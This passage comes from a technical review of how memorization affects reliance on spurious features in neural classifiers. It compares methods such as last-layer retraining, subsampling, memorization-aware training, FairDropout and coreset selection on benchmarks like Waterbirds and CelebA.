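Learning of the core feature declined more gradually in a test with coloured digits, where the label depended on the digit and colour was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 93.8% when colour and label agreed in 80% of the training pictures, 91.6% at 95% and 80.4% at 99.5%. At 99.5%, the original network scored 0%. The network learned less about the digits as exceptions became rarer, but the last layer caused most of the drop in accuracy. The network trained for only five passes through the data, so memorization may not have caused either problem.

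Some theoretical work predicts that networks learn the core feature much more weakly. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses how closely the weights of a two-layer convolutional network align with each feature. Under ERM, the weights quickly align with the spurious feature, while their alignment with the core feature hardly changes. This result does not describe the usual experiments on Waterbirds, which start from pretrained networks that already have useful core features. In the toy model of Bayat and colleagues, memorization leaves the core feature unlearned, but the model is linear and has no separate representation to examine.

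*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) identifies a different problem: the representation can mix the core and spurious features. A convolutional network computes features at every position in the picture and then averages them over all positions. If the same channel responds to a digit in one place and a vehicle in another, the average combines both responses, and the last layer can't separate them. The study used pictures that combine digits with everyday objects, and a score that rises as predictions depend less on the digit, which is the spurious feature. ERM scored 69.9% and last-layer retraining scored 81.6%. The core feature was present, but retraining could not completely remove the digit's influence.

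*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) also found, using medical data, that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. High accuracy after retraining therefore shows that the core feature is available, but doesn't show that the new classifier has stopped using the spurious one.

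### What memorization prevents

Memorization may explain why the last layer gives the core feature too little weight. If it is the whole explanation, retraining that layer on new pictures should help even without balancing the groups, because the network has not memorized those pictures and still misclassifies many of the minority ones. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) seemed to find this effect. Holding back 5% of the training data to retrain the last layer gave better worst-group accuracy than ERM on three of four datasets, even though the held-back data were as unbalanced as the rest.

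Hill and colleagues could not confirm this when they controlled the balance of the groups. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority, separately for the network's training data and the retraining data. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the retraining data were better balanced than the training data. It brought no real gain when the two were equally unbalanced, and it did harm when the retraining data were less balanced. They attribute the earlier gains mainly to differences in class and group balance. Under ERM, then, the last layer gives too little weight to the core feature even when it is trained on images that the network has never seen. The majority's greater influence on the average loss can explain this without memorization.

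Memorization matters when training is designed to correct that imbalance. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on all the data, drawing each group equally often. On CelebA, this gave 56.1% worst-group accuracy with training images and 67.7% with held-out ones. The held-out set had the same group proportions and fewer blond men, so it probably did better because the network had not already been trained on it. On Waterbirds, the figures were 76.5% and 89.2%.

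We would expect this from the theory of reweighting, since training pictures that the network has already fitted leave few errors to correct. New minority pictures still produce errors, and the last layer can reduce them by giving more weight to the core feature.

Memorization therefore does not stop pretrained networks from learning the core feature on Waterbirds and CelebA. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that once a network has fitted its minority examples, they do much less to make the last layer use what the earlier layers have learned. For networks trained from random weights on a few thousand pictures, memorization might still keep the core feature out of the representation, but no experiment has separated that effect from a lack of data.

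## Does worst-group accuracy rise when memorization is made harder or unnecessary?

If memorization keeps a network from using the core feature, worst-group accuracy should rise when the network can't memorize its minority examples or gains little by doing so. Researchers have tested this by changing the training data, the loss and the network. Most of these changes also give minority examples more influence on training, which could by itself raise worst-group accuracy.

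### Discarding majority examples

Subsampling reduces every group to the size of the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 (3.4%) in CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train models of many sizes on such subsets. Larger models now had lower worst-group and average error, both on the two image datasets and in the simulation.

On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, which was the smallest one. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. But a large ERM network trained on all the data had an average error of 4.6%, so subsampling improved accuracy for blond men but considerably lowered average accuracy.

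The earlier worked example, with 900 majority and 100 minority examples, shows why discarding data can change which feature a large model uses. The squared weight size was 463 for the solution that relied on the core feature and 361 for the one that relied on the spurious feature. Discarding 800 majority examples reduces the core solution's squared weight size to about 93, because the core feature is noisy and had left examples in every group short of the margin. It reduces the spurious solution's by only about 32, because that solution had needed little weight to fit the majority. With equal groups, the best weight on the spurious feature is zero.

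Subsampling also works in the toy model where the core feature has no noise. With 100 majority and 100 minority examples left and a squared noise length of 1,000, the max-margin classifier stops using the spurious feature and classifies new minority examples correctly. It still gets about five-sixths of each training example's margin from that example's own noise. A model can therefore memorize heavily without failing on the minority, as long as it otherwise relies on the core feature.

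Subsampling is a weak test of the causal claim because it removes the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, so almost any explanation of why networks use the background would predict an improvement. Comparing it with reweighting is more informative, because both methods give the groups equal influence on the loss but only subsampling changes what a model has to do to fit every example. Reweighting lost most of its benefit in large models and subsampling did not, as the memorization account predicts.

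In *Why Does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation based on extreme value theory, which describes the outermost values in a sample. A max-margin boundary depends on the examples closest to it, and a large group tends to have more extreme examples than a small one. This shifts the boundary towards the small group, and discarding data from the large group restores the symmetry. They argue that this matters when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common.

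If two normally distributed groups have 3,498 and 56 examples and their centres are six standard deviations apart, the outermost example typically lies about 3.6 standard deviations from the centre in the large group and 2.3 in the small one. This difference moves the boundary from 3 to about 2.4 standard deviations from the small group's centre and raises that group's error from 0.1% to 0.9%. The shift can be much larger with heavier tails. If the share of examples beyond a distance $d$ falls like $1/d^3$, the large group extends about four times as far as the small one.

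This mechanism does not require a spurious feature. It also predicts that reweighting should fail where subsampling works, so that comparison does not distinguish between the two explanations. Subsampling also helped in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, which used normally distributed noise, so heavy tails are not necessary for the effect, though they could still contribute to it in photographs.

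### Limiting the size of the weights

Strong regularization is a more direct test because it leaves the data unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on squared weight size until even their large models could no longer fit every training example. The worst-group error of large reweighted models fell substantially, and their average error rose. The worst-group error of ERM models, already poor, stayed about the same or got worse. Subsampled models did well with or without the penalty.

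This pattern fits the memorization account well. Making memorization harder should help only if the objective counts errors on the minority heavily, and ERM doesn't. However, the penalty restricts the weights on the core and spurious features as well as limiting memorization. It also didn't remove the effect of model size everywhere. In the main comparison, which used the same strong penalty at every size, the best reweighted model was still a small one on CelebA and in the simulation, while larger models did better on Waterbirds.

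### Shifting a network's outputs

Bayat and colleagues designed memorization-aware training (MAT) to counter memorization without group labels for the training set. It works in four steps:

1. Two networks each train on a random half of the training set, using a procedure that encourages them to rely on spurious features.
2. Each network predicts the labels of the half it has not seen, so it can't have memorized those pictures.
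3. A table of predicted against true labels turns these predictions into calibrated probabilities $p^{\text{ho}}(y \mid x)$, where "ho" stands for held-out.
4. A new network $f$ trains on all the data, with the logarithms of these probabilities added to its outputs.

The loss for example $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log\, \text{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)_{y_i}$$

where softmax turns the outputs for the different labels into probabilities.

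Suppose the two biased networks classify Waterbirds pictures entirely by background. They predict "landbird" for all 3,554 pictures with a land background, of which 56 show waterbirds. For a gull in a forest, the calibrated probabilities are 1.6% for "waterbird" and 98.4% for "landbird". Their natural logarithms are about −4.15 and −0.02.

If the new network starts with equal outputs for both labels, the shift lowers its training probability for "waterbird" from 50% to 1.6% and raises the loss on this picture from 0.69 to 4.15. To reach a training probability of 90%, the output for "waterbird" must exceed the output for "landbird" by 6.3, compared with 2.2 under ERM. The network must therefore extract much stronger evidence from the picture itself.

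| Group | Calibrated probability of the true label | Lead needed for 90% under MAT | Lead needed for 90% under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.6% | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Landbird on water | 14.8% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Waterbird on water | 85.2% | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Landbird on land | 98.4% | −1.9 | 2.2 |

The predicted probability of "landbird" for a landbird on land reaches 90% even if the network's own output favours "waterbird" by 1.9 in log-odds. The shift already accounts for the background, so the network gains little by learning it again.

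At the start of training, this has the same effect as reweighting. The gull influences the network's parameters about 62 times as much as a landbird on land does, as it would with group weights. Among pictures with a land background, the 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds have equal total influence, so training doesn't push the network to associate that background with either label. Any improvement from MAT could therefore come from emphasizing minority examples instead of from reducing memorization.

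Bayat and colleagues argue that shifts and example weights have different effects in the long run. They trained a logistic regression on 100 two-dimensional points and found that weighting some of the examples still led to the max-margin boundary, while a shift led to a different one. But that shift grew in proportion to the size of the model's weights, whereas the shift in MAT stays fixed throughout training because the biased networks have already made their predictions. Kini and colleagues proved that such fixed shifts have no effect on linear models in the limit of long training. MAT's benefit therefore probably arises well before that limit, and Bayat and colleagues do stop training at the point where worst-group accuracy on validation data is highest.

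Their results are nevertheless large improvements over ERM. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for pretrained ResNet-50 and BERT models:

| Method | Group labels available for | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| MAT | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
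| ERM | Neither | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| MAT | Neither | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| Group DRO with inferred groups | Neither | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |

With group labels for validation, MAT reduced average accuracy from 97.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA.

The last row of the table comes from earlier work that inferred groups from the mistakes of the same kind of biased networks, then trained with group DRO. This method did about as well as MAT on the first three datasets and better on CivilComments. The useful part of MAT may therefore be finding the examples that go against the spurious correlation, and the logit shift may be one of several ways to emphasize them.

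The best evidence of reduced memorization comes from self-influence scores. On Waterbirds, MAT lowered these scores overall and made them similar for minority and majority pictures. Group DRO lowered them less, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 1.6 points below MAT's, so differences in self-influence do not closely match differences in accuracy. A shift that makes the network learn to recognize the bird would also lower self-influence, even if memorization had not caused the original failure.

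### Confining memorization to part of the network

FairDropout, Nanfack and Belilovsky's method, sets aside separate parts of the network for shared and example-specific information. It adapts a technique that Maini and colleagues developed for label noise in small networks.

FairDropout divides the channels of one layer into a general set and a "memorizing" set. During training, each picture uses all the general channels and a fixed random selection of the memorizing ones, with the other memorizing channels switched off. In the CelebA demonstration, the general set contains 20% of the channels, and each picture gets about 20% of the rest. In a layer with 1,000 channels, a picture would use 200 general channels and about 160 of the 800 memorizing ones. At test time, the network switches off all the memorizing channels.

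The network is meant to store each picture's details in that picture's own channels, so that switching those channels off removes the details and leaves the shared rule. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at about 45% with the memorizing channels on and about 80% with them off. Both figures come from the same trained network, so differences in training data or objective cannot explain the gap.

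The improvement could still come from something other than memorization. Each memorizing channel is active for about a fifth of the training set, or 32,500 CelebA pictures, so it can learn general patterns as well as individual details. If those patterns include the link between men and dark hair, switching off the channels would help blond men without removing any memorized picture. It could also make the network more likely to label everyone blond. Switching off an equal number of general channels and comparing accuracy across all four groups would help separate these possibilities.

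When each picture got 10% of the memorizing channels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 71.7% with a general set of 20% to 59.5% with 40% and 56.1% with 50%. This fits the idea that a larger general set has room to memorize examples too, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that reducing the layer's capacity helps.

Nanfack and Belilovsky then compared FairDropout with other methods on five datasets, choosing all settings without group labels. They report that worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% with ERM to 75.6% with FairDropout on CelebA, and from 57.6% to 77.8% on Waterbirds. The gains were between 2 and 4 points on MultiNLI, pictures of cats and dogs, and chest X-rays.

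The ERM figures for CelebA and Waterbirds may have been swapped, because the 57.6% listed for Waterbirds is more than 12 points below every other method's result on that dataset. If they were, the gains would be 18 points on CelebA and about 9 on Waterbirds. Balancing the classes by resampling would then appear to raise accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1% but barely help on Waterbirds. Whether or not the figures were swapped, better settings or class balancing can achieve part of the 35-point difference in the CelebA demonstration.

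Retraining the last layer on class-balanced validation data raised FairDropout's accuracy further, to 77.6% on CelebA and 89.9% on Waterbirds. The same retraining after ERM gave 73.7% and 89.0%. FairDropout's advantage on Waterbirds was only 0.9 points. Its 3.9-point advantage on CelebA suggests that it may also improve the representation there.

#### Training against a pruned copy

You and colleagues tried to stop a network from relying on a few channels for minority examples. They first trained it with ERM. At the start of each later pass through the data, they copied the network and zeroed the 0.01% of the copy's channels with the largest weights or gradients. They then trained the original both to predict the labels and to match its features for one altered version of an image to the copy's features for another.

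Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points on Waterbirds and 10.77 on CelebA for ResNet-50. A small vision transformer gained 23.83 and 9.45 points.

These gains are weak evidence about memorization because the second stage changes several things at once. It adds a contrastive loss, which trains the network to match two versions of the same picture, and replaces cross-entropy with a squared error. You et al. also expect the method to emphasize difficult examples, because the pruned copy differs most from the original on them. Fine-tuning against an unpruned copy would show how much removing channels contributes to the gains.

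### Choosing which examples to keep

Subsampling keeps every example in the smallest group and chooses at random from the others. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared other ways of selecting examples on ten datasets with spurious correlations. A coreset is a small part of a dataset, selected to train a model almost as well as the whole dataset would.

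One of their difficulty scores, EL2N, measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the true label. Difficult examples include more members of the minority, so selecting them weakens the spurious correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data:

| Dataset | Random | Random, balanced by group | Most difficult | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
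| CelebA | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |

Balancing by group beat random selection on seven of the ten datasets and did worse on three. The balanced selections did not always have equal groups, because no example could appear twice. For example, selecting 40% of Waterbirds requires 1,918 pictures, but the dataset has only 240 minority pictures.

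On CelebA, contrary to the usual pattern, selecting the easiest examples gave the best result. This may have more to do with class balance than with memorization. Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes as far as the data allowed. If they used the usual training set, half of a 40% selection is about 32,500 pictures, more than the 24,267 blond faces available. Every such selection would then include every blond face, including all the blond men, and the methods would differ only in which non-blond faces they kept. Leaving out the non-blond faces that most resemble blond ones would make a network more likely to classify any face as blond.

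In very small coresets, balancing the groups was not enough to ensure good worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group but varied their difficulty. On Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars, training on the hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than training on random ones. In several cases where selecting the hardest examples had failed badly, leaving out the hardest 3% of the whole dataset helped. Those examples may be mislabelled, or so unusual that fitting them doesn't help a network classify the rest of the group.

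#### Separate scores for the bird and the background

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) computes two difficulty scores for each picture, because a single score can't distinguish a hard bird from an ordinary bird on an unusual background. A biased network trains first, giving more weight after each pass to the examples it already fits well. A second network then trains with the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities added to its outputs, much as in MAT. A picture's spurious score is its average loss in the first network over training, and its core score is its average loss in the second. These averages substitute for Feldman's memorization score, which takes more computation and which earlier work had linked to accumulated loss.

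The method's theoretical analysis shows why one score is not enough. In the simplified model, if the spurious feature is strong and common enough, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below $\log 2$ for every majority example and above it for every minority example. A loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, corresponds to giving each label a probability of 50%. During that period, the spurious attribute alone determines which side of the threshold an example falls on, however clear its core feature is. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50's response to the background alone also settled much faster than its response to the bird alone.

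To build a coreset, the method groups pictures with high spurious scores, which should mostly be minority pictures, and includes as many of them as fit. It fills the remaining places with other pictures, chosen by core score. An ERM network trained on just 10% of the data then reached the following worst-group accuracies:

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
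| All, balanced by class | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random 10%, balanced by group | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% selected by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the method did about as well as random selection balanced across known groups, so most of the gain can come from balance. It did better on coloured digits and MetaShift, so the choice of examples within groups may also matter, although the balanced result for digits varied by almost 14 points between runs. These comparisons did not include CelebA.

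Keeping a random tenth of the pictures in Waterbirds reduced average accuracy only from 98.0% to 96.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell by 19 points. Of the two toy models, only the one with a noise-free core feature predicts such a fall. But a random tenth contains only about six waterbirds on land, so the network may have had too few examples of that group to learn from.

None of these selection methods makes memorization harder, because a network that can fit 4,795 pictures can fit 480 of them even more easily. The methods keep the unusual examples that ERM networks are most likely to memorize, and this changes which rule is useful for fitting the data.

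### When memorizing rare examples helps

If Feldman is right that accuracy on rare subtypes can depend on memorizing them, preventing memorization should lower that accuracy. In their regression experiments, Bayat and colleagues call memorization good when the model has learned the true relationship and uses noise only to fit label errors, bad when noise replaces part of that relationship, and ugly when the model has no noise to use and distorts its predictions instead.

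They connect Feldman's findings with good memorization, but in their experiment the memorized details are pure noise, and memorizing them is harmless but never helps on a new example. In Feldman's theory, memorizing an example helps the model on other examples of the same subtype because they resemble it.

Whether memorization is useful depends on what else the network can learn from the training set. CelebA contains plenty of blond women, so a network can learn what blond hair looks like without memorizing any blond men. If it fits each blond man through some other detail of his photograph, training puts less pressure on it to use what it has learned about hair. But if a bird species has only one training picture, fitting that picture may be the best the network can do.

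Some of the experiments on these datasets support Feldman's view. Strong regularization did not help the minority group under ERM, and sometimes increased its error. In the last-layer experiments, networks also learned something useful from minority examples. The interventions that raised worst-group accuracy either kept minority examples in the training set and gave them more influence, or removed part of what the network had learned, but only after training was complete.

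Researchers could compare the two views directly on Waterbirds, because the original bird collection labels every species. They could make memorization harder in a reweighted network and measure accuracy separately for common species on unusual backgrounds and for species with very few training pictures. The memorization account predicts an improvement for the common species, while Feldman's theory predicts a loss for the rare ones, effects that worst-group accuracy combines in one number.
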